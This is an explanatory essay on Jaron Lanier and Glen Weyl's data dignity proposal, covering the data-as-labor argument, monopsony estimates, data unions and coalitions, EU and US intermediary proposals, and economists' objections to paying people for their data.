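# Lanier and Weyl's data dignity proposal and mediators of individual data

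## The case for paying people for their data

Data dignity is the view that people should have a say over the data they help create, and that the companies using that data should credit and pay them for it. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist long at Microsoft, and E. Glen Weyl, an economist then at Microsoft Research and Yale, wrote about the idea in a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* essay. They proposed that people bargain through organizations they named mediators of individual data (MIDs). The economic argument within data dignity, called data as labor, is that supplying data is a kind of work and should earn pay.

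Lanier and Weyl object to an arrangement that most people enter several times a day. Search engines, maps and social networks are free to use, but the companies behind them record what users do, use those records to improve their software, and sell advertisers access to people they can now describe in detail. A reporter on WVPE, an Indiana public radio station, added up the value of what such services had just supplied, including help with a sink, a restaurant guide, a map of New York and a photograph shared with friends, and got about $130. Users do get something for their data, but Lanier and Weyl doubt that barter is a good way to buy it.

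### From micropayments to a labor market

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier set out the first version of the idea. He argued that if observing a person yields data that helps a robot hold a conversation, or a campaign find its voters, whoever uses the data owes that person money, because the data would not exist without them. He was worried about automation. Recorded music once supported a sizeable middle class, including the people who pressed and delivered the discs. When music became a network service, most of the gains went to companies that gave it away and gathered data about listeners. Lanier expected the same to happen in driving, manufacturing and even heart surgery, with people still supplying the data and the owners of the largest computers keeping the proceeds. He used the term "siren server" for a dominant platform that profits from data it gets free or very cheaply.

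In *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (Been, 2013), Lanier explains how the money would move. Links on the web run one way, so the author of a page cannot see who links to it. Ted Nelson, who worked on the idea of digital networks in the 1960s, had wanted links to be visible from both ends, and Lanier would attach a small payment to each link. A translator whose phrases were used as examples in an automatic translation system would collect small royalties, which over a lifetime would add up to something like wealth. People would pay each other directly rather than through a company.

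The critic Evgeny Morozov had asked what paying for data would do for cab drivers who lose their work to self-driving cars and never contributed to the maps. Lanier answered that streets change, so somebody has to keep reporting the potholes, and that a report is worth more when few others can make it. The cab drivers would have to find something else to do. The scheme would therefore pay people who hold rare and current data, who need not be the people who lost their jobs. Lanier was confident that the payments would spread across a broad middle class, but he gave Been only a theoretical argument for this, without figures.

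Weyl contributed the economics. He and Lanier wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) with three co-authors, as a five-page paper for the American Economic Association's annual meeting. Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner make the same case at greater length in chapter 5 of *Radical Markets*. In *A Diamond in the Economic Rough*, the computer scientist Newport described the paper as a translation of Lanier's book into more precise economic terms. That is mostly right, but Lanier's position on unions changed. In 2013 he wanted a middle class that did not depend on them, and by 2018 he and his co-authors were recommending a union for data suppliers.

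The paper contrasts data as capital with data as labor on five points, beginning with ownership. Data as capital is the present arrangement, in which firms collect data as a by-product of use and own the returns. Data now belongs in practice to the company, but the authors think it should belong to the user and mainly benefit the user. This would also change incentives, because sending the returns to firms encourages entrepreneurs, whereas sending them to users would encourage ordinary people to supply more and better data.

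Their third point is about the future of work. People who think of data as capital tend to expect AI to displace workers, so they support a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) or reserving the jobs AI does badly for humans. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues see machine learning as one more technology that makes workers more productive, and they expect it to create a new class of "data jobs". The fourth point is about self-esteem, which people could seek in leisure and offline life or find in data work. The last point is about the social contract. Users now accept surveillance in return for free services. A market in data labor would need institutions strong enough to check the platforms, which Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues describe using the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's phrase "countervailing power".

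The authors admit that the binary is too stark. Computing power, programmers, entrepreneurs and network effects all contribute to the value of a data-driven service, firms record and organize the data, and nobody had measured how much each adds. They claim only that the users' proper share is not negligible, because the returns to data might fall slowly or even rise. When a statistician estimates one fixed quantity, each extra data point soon adds very little, but a machine learning system with much more data may be able to take on a harder and more valuable task.

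### The costs of free data

Barter brings in the data that people give off while consuming, such as clicks and photographs, but much less about how they do their jobs. Workers expect pay for that data, and employers will not give an AI company their internal records for free. According to the paper, AI companies instead pay strangers to label data on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, or get feedback from people who came for something else, as the language app Duolingo and the reCAPTCHA security check do. Either way, the person who understands the material best, often the one who produced it, has no particular reason to help. The paper suggests this may partly explain why AI had done so little for productivity by 2018.

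That last suggestion looks wrong now, because developers have since built far more capable systems, largely from writing they did not pay for. Relying on free data may have slowed them, but it did not stop them. Posner and Weyl offer a historical parallel. British wages barely moved in early industrialization, and wages and productivity both grew faster once unions had countered employers' power. They concede that many other things were happening at the time, so the parallel is only an illustration.

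The argument about distribution starts from the fact that Facebook, Google and Microsoft had market values similar to Walmart's or greater, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the workers. Labor has traditionally received 60–70% of income across the economy, and the paper puts the share at these companies at a small fraction of that, based on estimates its authors call primitive. Lanier had made the same complaint more sharply in a passage reprinted in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, where he said that investors will value a company in the tens of billions for its data about ordinary people, yet cannot imagine that those people have anything valuable to offer. A low labor share shows who receives the income, but we can't infer from it how much of that income users produced.

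According to Longreads' *We All Work for Facebook* (2019), Lanier and Weyl estimated in their *Harvard Business Review* essay that many Americans would make $500 to $1,000 a year from their data at the time, a figure they thought low. They estimated that if AI grew to 10% of the US economy, an average family of four could receive $20,000, though everyone would also pay a little more for services.

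The larger figure would require giving the suppliers of data most of the proceeds. US output in 2018 was a little over $20 trillion, for about 327 million people. A tenth of that is roughly $25,000 for every four people, so a payment of $20,000 would give the suppliers of data about four-fifths of everything AI produced, leaving the rest to cover engineers, chips and investors. If output per head had grown by a fifth before AI reached 10% of the economy, the suppliers' share would still be about two-thirds, which is as much as all workers together get in the whole economy.

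Critics point to much lower figures. Technology Liberation Front's *How do you value data?* (2019), a post on a blog hostile to technology regulation, notes that Facebook's revenue was around $112 per user in the United States and Canada, that advertisers typically pay half a cent for a profile, and that a Dutch student who auctioned all his personal data got €350. The comparison is unfair to the $20,000 estimate, since Lanier and Weyl were supposing an AI economy that did not yet exist. It is a stronger objection to the lower estimate. Even $500 a year is over four times Facebook's revenue per user, before any costs, so the money would have to come from many companies at once. The resale prices are weaker evidence, because data can be worth a lot to the company that serves the user and almost nothing to anyone else, and because prices in a market where sellers have no bargaining power are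 a poor guide to what they would get if they had some.

### Monopsony

A monopsony is a market with one buyer, or a few, who can hold down the price paid to sellers. In a Brookings commentary on the paper *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl describe it as a monopoly turned upside down. A monopsonist buys less to keep the price down, much as a monopolist sells less to keep it up.

How far down depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*: the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when pay rises by 1%. Suppose each unit of data is worth *v* to a platform, which pays *w* for it. A slightly higher *w* attracts some extra units, and the platform gains *v* − *w* on each. It must also pay the increase on every unit it was already getting. The platform stops raising pay when the gain and the cost balance, which happens where (*v* − *w*)/*w* = 1/*e*. Rearranged, the sellers' share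 of the value is

*w*/*v* = *e*/(1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 2, sellers get two-thirds of what their data is worth to the buyer. At 0.5 they get a third, and at 0.1 an eleventh. In a fully competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because a buyer who cut pay at all would lose every seller, and the sellers get the whole value. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) collected 73 studies of labor markets and found a median elasticity of 1.9. By this rule, the typical worker would get about 65% of the value of their work.

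MTurk is at the very bottom of that range. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues relied on early results from a study that Dube, Jacobs and colleagues later published in full as *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020). Dube and colleagues reanalyzed five experiments that randomized payments on the site, and separately used a statistical method to isolate near-random differences in pay across a large set of scraped tasks. Both approaches gave elasticities of around 0.1. In an image-tagging experiment that Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers who had finished a screening task could continue at a random rate between 5 and 15 cents an image. With an elasticity of 0.1, tripling the rate brings in about 12% more work. This is surprising because workers on the site can choose among so many tasks.

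The 2018 paper's other evidence came from inside Microsoft, which rewards people with loyalty points for searching on Bing. The authors found that the number of searches by active members responded even less to the reward than work on MTurk did, but they called this ongoing work and gave no figure. They reasoned that if a small employer on MTurk has so much power over its workers, a siren server must have far more over its users. That may well be true, but they inferred it from a comparison, and the paper has no measured elasticity for Facebook or Google.

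A low elasticity also doesn't prove that pay is low. Caldwell and colleagues stress that it measures the power a buyer has, and that a minimum wage, or the need to keep workers trying hard, can stop the buyer from using that power. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that freelancers on platforms for short remote jobs keep a substantial share of the surplus even though job seekers far outnumber jobs, partly because freelancers differ from one another and searching takes clients time and effort. This offers limited reassurance to people who supply clicks, since one person's clicks are usually as useful as another's. Posner and Weyl suggest that monopsony may be holding data wages at zero, but then correct themselves and say that the wage is whatever the free services are worth to the user. The elasticities don't show whether that is more or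 less than an eleventh of the data's value.

A bigger difficulty follows from the same formula. The smaller *e* is, the worse the underpayment, but the less extra data better pay would bring. If the elasticity stays at 0.1, raising pay elevenfold, from an eleventh of the data's value to all of it, increases supply by about 27%. At 0.5, pay only triples and supply rises by about 73%. Even these figures probably overstate the gain, because they describe supply to a single buyer, and some of the increase comes from people leaving other buyers. If every platform raised its pay together, none would gain people from the others.

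Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues read their low elasticities as a sign that monopsony may be blocking productivity gains, but this looks wrong for the quantity of data. They could still be right for two reasons, though the MTurk and Bing results support neither. First, people may respond more when they have longer to adjust. In one setting that Caldwell and colleagues cite, the long-run elasticity was more than three times the short-run one. Second, the productivity argument was always largely about quality, about what experts and firms know and now hold back, whereas the experiments counted tasks. The distributive argument still holds, because if people would supply most of the data anyway, the gap between its value and its price is mainly a transfer from users to platforms.

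### Whether supplying data is labor

These arguments apply the economics of wages to supplying data, which few people would call a job. Weyl said on WVPE that data sounded to him like labor because it is useful to companies, intimate, and belongs to the person it comes from. Those traits would describe a blood donation equally well. Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, gives a more careful answer in *Business Ethics Quarterly*.

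Jonker argues that supplying data mostly does not count as work by everyday standards. We think of work as important and effortful, as taking priority over other activities, and as deserving thanks and pay. An investment analyst who plays *Call of Duty* to unwind cannot reasonably tell her family that she is too busy for dinner, but a professional player practicing the same maneuver can. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the university, and hardly anyone would say she is also working for the search company, although her query helps train its software. Jonker takes this to explain why the proposal seems odd to people, but it does not show that the proposal is mistaken, because those everyday standards developed around industrial jobs.

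Labor law is based instead on workers' weak bargaining position. Nearly everyone has to sell their labor, an employer can do without one worker more easily than the worker can do without the wage, and the contract leaves the employer a lot of discretion afterwards. Platform users are in much the same position. It is hard to live online without giving up data, a platform loses little when one person leaves, and its terms usually let it reuse the data for purposes it didn't name at the start. Jonker concludes that regulators have good reason to treat data as labor, whatever "labor" means in everyday speech.

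Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is a well-known attack on the same companies, denies that supplying data is labor, on the ground that nobody pays for it. Users are a source of raw material in her account. But pay is a doubtful test of labor, because parents and carers work without it, and Posner and Weyl compare data work to this kind of unrecognized labor. Zuboff also holds that the platforms' profits ultimately come from what they extract from users. This gives users roughly the role Marx gave workers, so she and Jonker disagree less about the substance than about whether to call it labor.

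More importantly, Jonker disagrees with the 2018 paper about why users have so little bargaining power. The paper blames monopsony and lists competition first among its remedies, while doubting that competition would be enough. Jonker argues that users would remain weak even if many platforms competed, because one person's data adds almost nothing to any of them, so threatening to withdraw it gives that person no leverage. This is also a problem for the wage argument, because a competitive market pays what one more unit is worth. If that is close to zero, each user would earn very little even without monopsony. Users could bargain only if a great many of them could withhold their data together, which is the job Lanier and Weyl give to mediators.

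## Mediators of individual data and attempts to build them

Lanier and Weyl's 2018 essay, "A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society", supplied the proposal's terminology. TechTarget's encyclopedia entry *data dignity* credits the essay with the term "data dignity" and describes a market in which people would be paid for their data and would pay for services that use other people's data. According to TechTarget, Lanier wanted the scheme to start small and grow to include mediators of individual data (MIDs). A 2023 essay by Lanier, quoted by NAB Amplify, names unions, guilds and professional groups as possible MIDs. *Radical Markets*, published a few months before the 2018 essay, is the best source on how an MID would force a company to negotiate.

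### How a data union would bargain

A data union would start by promising people higher payments for their data. Once it had enough members to matter, it would approach Facebook or Google, and if the company refused to negotiate, the union would call a strike. In the simplest version, members stay off the service for a day. Posner and Weyl also suggest a stronger version, in which members reach their Facebook accounts through a platform run by the union. The union can then restrict access during a strike instead of relying on members' willpower. They think an internet service provider could already organize this, though it would have to set itself up as a labor union to avoid antitrust charges.

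The people who supply the data also see the ads, so a strike is also a boycott. Posner and Weyl compare it to autoworkers who could stop both making and buying GM's cars. They also expect network effects, which normally keep people on a platform, to help the strikers, because it would be embarrassing to log in while all your friends were striking.

The boycott would probably hurt a platform more than the loss of data, since a platform that loses a day of clicks still has years of older ones. But a company could easily sit out a short strike. Facebook was earning $112 a year per user in the United States and Canada, so a million people staying away for a day would cost it about $300,000, and less if advertisers spent the money a day later. An effective strike would need tens of millions of people to stay away for weeks, which is hard to imagine unless the union controls access to the platform.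 But the platform could refuse logins that came through the union, and members might not want an organization that can lock them out of their own accounts. Posner and Weyl concede that data unions might abuse their authority, but they think the gains are larger as long as there is no market in data labor.

They give the union two other jobs, both borrowed from industrial unions. It would vet members and certify the quality of their data, and it would help them develop their skills and navigate complicated systems without spending too much time. These jobs matter because the productivity argument for paying people depends on getting better data, and a strike doesn't improve quality. The union might also do best by supplying many companies instead of one, which would weaken the largest platforms' control over data.

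Even a successful strike only gets the company to negotiate, and the two sides must then agree on a price. Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019), a post by an economist who had recently taken part in a dispute over music royalties, warns that this is hard even with clear property rights, collecting agencies and a regulator. Music has all of these, and economists still argue about how to structure the price, let alone what it should be.

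### From selling data to governing it

The data union that Posner and Weyl describe exists mainly to get its members paid. RadicalxChange, a nonprofit foundation led by the former antitrust lawyer Matt Prewitt, kept the collective bargaining but widened its purpose because of what economists call data externalities. A data externality is the effect on other people when one person discloses data that also reveals something about them. Such effects are common enough that *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) treats individual data as really "social data".

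*Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) uses the genetic testing company 23andMe to show that whether a data transaction does net good or harm can depend on how many people we count. For a customer who gives the company their genetic data and learns about their ancestry, the deal looks good. For the family as a whole it looks bad, because relatives share much of that DNA and may want to keep it private. The transaction benefits a much larger group if the data helps researchers diagnose inherited diseases, but harms a still larger one if insurers use it to discriminate against people prone to those diseases. The terms between 23andMe and its customer reflect none of these wider effects. Market prices can favor the worse use of information even in simple cases. In the paper's example, the location of an oasis is worth more to a buyer who wants to fence it off than to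 a lost hiker.

*Solving the Social Dilemma* (Erichsen and Prewitt, 2020) concludes that individual control over data is impossible, not just difficult. The same email sits in two people's inboxes, and if one of them has total control over it, they can show it to anyone, which leaves the other with no control. Individual choice also leads to a race to the bottom. Prewitt points out in *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* that it made little sense to keep your messages away from Gmail once most of the people you wrote to were using it. Someone whose data is already mostly exposed has little left to protect and may as well sell the rest cheaply.

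This is a strong objection to selling genomes, contacts or locations one person at a time, but it matters much less for the translators in Lanier's original scheme, whose phrases reveal little about anyone else. It also doesn't follow that a group's consent is enough where one person's is not, since a group's data can expose people outside it. Henderson and Prewitt accept this, which is why they want a regulator above the groups.

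RadicalxChange turned these ideas into a draft law, which it sketched in 2019 and released in 2020 as the Data Freedom Act. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Prewitt, Weyl and others wrote the first draft. Henderson and Prewitt trace the movement back to Lanier's 2013 book, but the Act and its version of the mediator, the data coalition, are RadicalxChange's work. A coalition would be a fiduciary, legally obliged to put its members' interests first, and its members would control it democratically. The Act, which no legislature has passed, also outlines how coalitions would settle conflicts, keep accounts and share profits with one another.

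Prewitt's essay describes an imagined life under such a law, as if written in 2022. Some coalitions guard their members' privacy, some support research and some try to earn money. Members vote directly or through delegates, and they can leave for another coalition. If a coalition can't agree on terms with Slack, its members can't use Slack. Coalitions even negotiate over a store's record that an unidentified person walked past on a Saturday afternoon.

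He argues that none of this could happen without legislation. The law would have to require companies to deal with coalitions, because otherwise companies would avoid them and buy data from the cheapest seller. Special rules would have to keep coalitions independent and settle disputes between coalitions whose data overlaps. People would also need to be able to lend a coalition their individual rights under European and Californian privacy law.

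Payment has become optional in this version, and someone who joined a privacy coalition might never earn anything. RadicalxChange does not seem to have fully settled the role of payment, because its later summary, *The Data Freedom Act*, presents the law largely as a new source of income for ordinary people.

### Unions, cooperatives and pilots

Activists in Amsterdam launched a data union, the Datavakbond, on May 23, 2018. The Star's *Facebook users unite!* (2018) reported that it hoped to elect leaders to negotiate directly with Facebook and Google. Its possible demands included payment, more information about how the companies used data, and a channel for complaints. Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union* asked whether the companies had anything to fear, given that the Dutch television host Arjen Lubach had recently failed to get people to quit Facebook.

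Five years later the union was still hoping to negotiate. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) describes it publishing a privacy toolkit, teaching digital literacy and campaigning for policy changes, but reports no agreement with either company. Duncan calls the data union model "largely unrealised", because the existing unions are advocacy groups that nobody recognizes as representing the people whose data is at stake. Even for conventional unions, legal recognition doesn't guarantee that a company will stay to negotiate. Canadian delivery workers won the right to unionize in 2020, and their employer, Foodora, left the country. Under pressure from the union, it paid about $3.5 million to those who had lost work.

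Data cooperatives have done better. Driver's Seat, owned by gig workers, pools data drivers generate on platforms such as Uber and helps them decide when and where to drive. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, supports noncommercial health research while protecting the interests of the people the data is about. Duncan describes both as working organizations in 2023 but gives no membership figures. The benefits are better decisions about work for drivers and control over research for Salus members, so neither cooperative is evidence that platforms will pay for data.

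These cooperatives work with data that members can collect or obtain themselves, so they don't need a platform's agreement. This makes them much easier to set up than a union, but it also means they have not tested the main idea behind MIDs, that organized users can make a dominant company pay. Swash, a browser plug-in, sells its users' browsing data and gives them some of the money, but its users are close to the individual sellers that RadicalxChange warns about. Erichsen and Prewitt listed it in 2020 among projects heading in the right direction, though they admitted that not all of these projects matched their own vision.

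By 2023 RadicalxChange had admitted that data coalitions had "struggled to gain momentum" without legal support. Henderson and Prewitt say coalitions had no way to prevent races to the bottom or to coexist with other groups holding overlapping data. They did not expect legislation soon, so they looked for what a coalition could do without it.

One idea is to control who can believe the data, since nobody can stop a member from copying it. Suppose a coalition wants to tell a member, Alice, that some fact is true. It sends her a cryptographic proof of the statement "either this fact is true or I am Alice". Alice knows she didn't produce the proof, so she can trust the fact. If she passes the proof on to Bob, he learns nothing, because Alice could have made it. To convince Bob, the coalition has to issue him his own proof, and its members can vote on whether to do so.

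A second idea is an escrow agent, a neutral party that sees both a buyer's question and the coalition's data, then decides whether to release the answer. Neither side could decide this without first seeing what the other wants to hide.

Henderson and Prewitt acknowledge that the proofs help only where outsiders can't check the facts for themselves. The proofs therefore don't help with much of the data that started the argument, such as users' clicks, which Facebook records directly and doesn't need anyone to vouch for. The tools suit material that a group holds privately, such as medical records or unpublished recordings, and RadicalxChange's own projects have moved toward this kind of material.

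RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes two attempts to build mediators. RadicalxChange worked with the arts organization Serpentine, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, and lawyers and researchers in London to help create a legal and governance framework for a dataset of UK choir recordings intended for AI training. It is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data without handing it over, to build an intermediary for news organizations. Publishers, or a body representing their whole sector, would use it to decide who may train AI systems on their journalism. RadicalxChange reports no payments from either project. The choir project has produced a working set of rules, but the two projects involve only a few choirs and newsrooms, while Lanier and Weyl had the general public in mind.

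### European rules for intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers for-profit "data intermediation services" and nonprofit "data altruism organisations". Duncan explains that an intermediary may collect, pool and share data about people, help them use their rights under the GDPR (the EU's general privacy law), and negotiate terms for a group. But this still doesn't meet one of Prewitt's conditions, because people can't delegate those rights to the intermediary.

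Henderson and Prewitt are only half right to complain that the act treats intermediaries as marketplaces and not as fiduciaries. Duncan notes that the act requires intermediaries to act in the best interest of the people they serve, which is in substance a fiduciary duty. Their broader complaint, that the act leaves control with individuals, is stronger. An intermediary can advise and negotiate for a thousand people, but each still decides separately, and nothing takes account of the relatives and friends whom the data also describes.

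In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the act and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law, the Data Act, which would make registration voluntary for intermediaries. Both versions regulate intermediaries, but neither requires platforms to negotiate with them. RadicalxChange asked for something closer to such a requirement in its *EU Data Union Strategy* submission ("union" here means the EU's common market in data, not an organization of workers). It wanted representatives of each sector to set prices and licensing terms that AI companies could not bypass.

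### Data Rights Associations

In August 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, published a detailed American plan for making companies negotiate. Daniel Cochrane of the institute wrote it with Prewitt, Lacey Strahm of OpenMined, and Salomé Viljoen, a law professor and critic of individual data rights. *Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Congress or the states create Data Rights Associations, nonprofit mediators that a regulator would certify. Much of the design comes from US labor law.

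An association would first have to show that it represents enough people. One suggested threshold is 25,000 members who use the company's product, and another is members who together bring the company an estimated $1 million a year. The company would then have to bargain in good faith. It could not refuse to meet, withhold relevant information, change the terms on its own, or offer people benefits for staying out of the association. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a neutral panel would choose one of them. This tends to moderate both sides' offers, because the panel is likely to reject an extreme one.

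Arbitration serves the purpose that Posner and Weyl gave to the strike, and it would greatly help small groups. At $112 a year each, about 9,000 Facebook users would meet the $1 million threshold. If the same people went on strike for a day, Facebook would lose less than $3,000.

Low thresholds create a different problem because a company with 200 million users could face 8,000 associations of 25,000 members each, and more if people joined several, as the plan allows. Cochrane and colleagues would let the company, or a majority of the associations, ask for a combined negotiation. A regulator would limit the number of bargaining groups, and associations would choose which to join. If too few joined one, the regulator would put all the associations in a single group, where large, medium and small associations could each block a deal.

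Associations would owe their members duties of care, loyalty and disclosure. Officers would have to avoid self-dealing and tell members what they need to know before a vote, and members could sue if they didn't. Members could leave, though perhaps only after giving notice or at set times. An association could support itself with membership fees, a cut of members' payments, or fees from the companies, which the law could set to prevent kickbacks.

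The plan deals with data externalities more directly than the Data Freedom Act's outline did. If an association won a ban on selling certain data to brokers, the company would by default have to apply it to everyone in a similar position, while payments would go only to members. Associations could also sue each other over permissions that unreasonably harmed their own members, which would give the relatives in the 23andMe example a way to object. But people who only want privacy could get much of it without joining, so associations that focus on privacy may struggle to recruit.

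Participation could be a problem too. Facebook let users vote on its data policies from 2009, but few did, and it ended the scheme in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues blame the design, because users could only accept or reject options that Facebook had written and knew far less than the company did. The design probably explains some of the low turnout, but many people may not want to vote on data policies. Duncan similarly doubts whether the public would take part in a constant stream of referendums. The plan tries to address this by building associations out of families, churches, small businesses and other existing groups, and by using software to match people with an association that shares their values.

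Arbitrators would still need to decide what data is worth. Choosing between two offers is easier than calculating a price from scratch, but the panel needs some standard for judging which offer is closer to the data's value. Cochrane and colleagues want people to be compensated in proportion to what their information contributes, but they don't say how a panel would measure that.

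## Objections from economists and privacy advocates

The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that users might gain nothing from payments for data, even if arbitrators could agree on a price. In a post on the blog Digitopoly, *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense*, he complained that Posner and Weyl had not worked out how paying for data would affect the price of the service.

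### Who ends up paying

In Gans's model, a service works better for a user the more data, *x*, she gives it. He uses algebra, but made-up numbers can illustrate the model. Suppose the service is worth 10*x* − *x*²/2 to her, and each unit of data she provides reduces her benefit by 2 through inconvenience or lost privacy. Her net benefit is then 8*x* − *x*²/2, which peaks at 32 when *x* = 8. A monopolist that charges for the service will ask for 8 units of data and a price of 32, leaving her no better off than without the service.

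Now suppose the law makes the platform pay her 1 per unit. If it still asks for 8 units, she receives 8, the deal is worth 40 to her, and the platform raises its price to 40. Its profit is still 32. If she can choose how much to supply, she supplies 9, because the pay covers part of her cost. The ninth unit improves the service by less than it costs her, so the total net benefit falls. The platform charges 40.5, pays out 9 and keeps 31.5, and she still gains nothing.

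This is a problem for data dignity, because Lanier and Weyl expect people to pay for services as well as earn money from data. Real users differ in how much they value a service, so at a single price many of them pay less than it is worth to them. But if everyone receives the same 8 for their data, the platform can still add 8 to everyone's price.

The model leaves out data that is useful to anyone besides the person who supplies it. A reader replied to Digitopoly that data from Google's translation service can give Google an advantage in other markets, with different customers. If each unit is also worth 1 to the platform in those markets, the ninth unit is worth supplying, and paying for it raises the platform's profit from 40 to 40.5. Payment makes the economy more efficient in this case, but the platform keeps the gain because it still sets the price of the service. Payment does help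 people who supply data without buying the service, such as many of Lanier's translators, because the platform can't recover the money through a subscription.

Free services funded by advertising are different, because they have no price to raise. Suppose a platform earns 6*x* − *x*²/4 in ad revenue from *x* units of data and decides how much to collect. Without paying for data, it collects 12 units, more than the 8 the user would prefer. If it has to pay, it stops when another unit would bring in less than the platform pays for it.

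| Required pay per unit | Data collected | Platform's profit | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 13 |

Gans compares setting a rate of pay for users' data to a minimum wage. A moderate rate doubles the user's benefit, mostly at the platform's expense. At that rate, the user would like to supply 10 units of data, but the platform wants only 8. A very high rate leaves the user worse off than no pay at all, because the platform nearly stops using the data that made the service good. The user may also lose some useful ads.

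Even the moderate rate helps only if the service stays free. If the platform responds by charging for access, the user is back in the first case. Gans accepts that there might be a sound case for requiring payment, but he calls for a proper model and evidence first.

### How much money there is

The objection that people would receive very little is easier to check. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported a net profit of $60.458 billion for 2025 and 3.58 billion daily users that December. Its profit for the year was therefore about $16.89 per daily user, or about $21 without a one-off tax charge.

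The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes the same point with older figures, from 2019. Facebook's revenue that year averaged about $7 per user per quarter worldwide, so EFF expects a "data dividend", its name for any scheme that makes companies pay for data, to bring each user perhaps a few dollars a year. Yet in Malwarebytes' *‘Data as property’ promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019), EFF analyst Hayley Tsukayama warns that dividing a company's ad revenue by its number of users does not measure what their data is worth.

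The two positions are compatible. Profit per user is roughly what Meta could hand over without changing anything else about its business. It could overstate what data is worth, because data is only one source of that profit. It could also understate it, because profit excludes the benefit users already get from a better service and what the data would be worth to other companies. Profit per user also varies widely between countries, since advertisers pay far more to reach Americans than most other people. And the average is a poor guide to the value of any one person's data, which adds almost nothing on its own.

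The calculation still adds to doubts about Lanier and Weyl's lower estimate of $500 a year. Meta's entire profit per user is about 3% of that, although American users bring in more than average.

### How other people's data lowers the price

A low price for personal data doesn't show that people care little about privacy. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) work out how far the race to the bottom that Prewitt describes can push the price down. If two users are very similar, each one's sale exposes the other, so neither can charge much even if both care a lot about privacy.

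In their model with two such users, the platform pays each of them

*p* = *v*(2 − *ρ*²)² / 2(4 − *ρ*²)

where *v* is how much each user values her privacy and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The platform's own value for the same information is set at 1. If *v* is also 1, the price falls from 0.5 when the users have nothing in common to 0.17 when they are perfectly correlated. Above a correlation of about 0.85, buying both people's data costs the platform less than buying one person's alone.

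The result can be very bad for users. Suppose two users have perfectly correlated data and value their privacy three times as much as the platform values the information, so the best outcome is no sale. The platform can still buy both users' data for 0.5 each, for a net gain of 1/3, while each user loses 1.5 after counting the payment. A user who refused alone would also lose 1.5, because the other's data would still expose her.

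If both refused, however, neither would lose anything, and an offer of 0.5 would not tempt either of them to start selling. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets whichever outcome it prefers. The possibility that both refuse is a good argument for a data union, because a union that persuaded them to do so would save them 3 in total without winning any payment. But refusing is much harder for billions of people who have already shared their data.

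Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. A person's data reveals just as much about other people whichever company buys it, and splitting users between platforms can make the service worse for everyone. This supports Jonker's view that users would have little bargaining power even without monopsony. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that closing the data market altogether can do more good than harm when people who don't much mind sharing their data reveal a lot about people who value their privacy highly.

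In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan study a company that buys data from consumers and resells it to firms. Because each consumer's data helps predict what others will do, the company can pay less for it. The company keeps people anonymous whenever anonymity is better for society. According to the paper, this policy also lets the company capture the entire value of the information as the number of consumers grows. An efficient market in data could therefore leave consumers with almost none of the proceeds.

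Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a mediator that works differently from Lanier and Weyl's. A trusted third party would collect everyone's data, including that of people who don't want to sell. Before passing on the sellers' data, it would remove whatever helps predict the people who aren't selling. In the model, this always does at least as well as either the ordinary market or no market. But the platform pays sellers only enough to make up for their lost privacy and keeps the rest of the gain. People who want privacy would also have to trust the mediator with the data they are trying to protect.

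### Ownership and user unions

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the opposite worry, that companies share too little data. Any number of firms can use the same data at once. Tesla's driving data could also make Waymo's cars safer, but Tesla has good reason to keep it from a competitor. If drivers owned the data, they could sell it to both companies. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti add that drivers would take their own privacy into account, which a company that owns the data has no reason to do.

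In Jones and Tonetti's main numerical example, firms would ideally share 56% of data with one another, taking privacy into account. Consumers who own their data sell 49% of it, whereas firms that own it sell only 13%. Welfare, measured as an equivalent amount of consumption, reaches more than 99% of the best possible level when consumers own the data, 93% when firms do, and only 40% when the law bans sales.

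These figures come from an illustration that Jones and Tonetti say is not a formal calibration to the US economy, so they are weaker evidence for paying people than they appear. The model assumes that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the model breaks down if Tesla's systems can't learn from Uber's or Waymo's data. The 40% figure is especially sensitive to this assumption, because most of the loss comes from firms no longer learning from one another. The model also leaves out firms that use data to charge some customers more, and it has no equivalent of the two users who expose each other.

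In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumers gain because more firms can use their data to make better products. The payments matter mainly because they give consumers a reason to sell to all of those firms. They don't leave consumers better off in themselves, because firms know that customers can sell their data and charge more for their products. With the baseline numbers, prices rise by about 4.8%, which cancels out what customers earn from the data, as in Gans's result.

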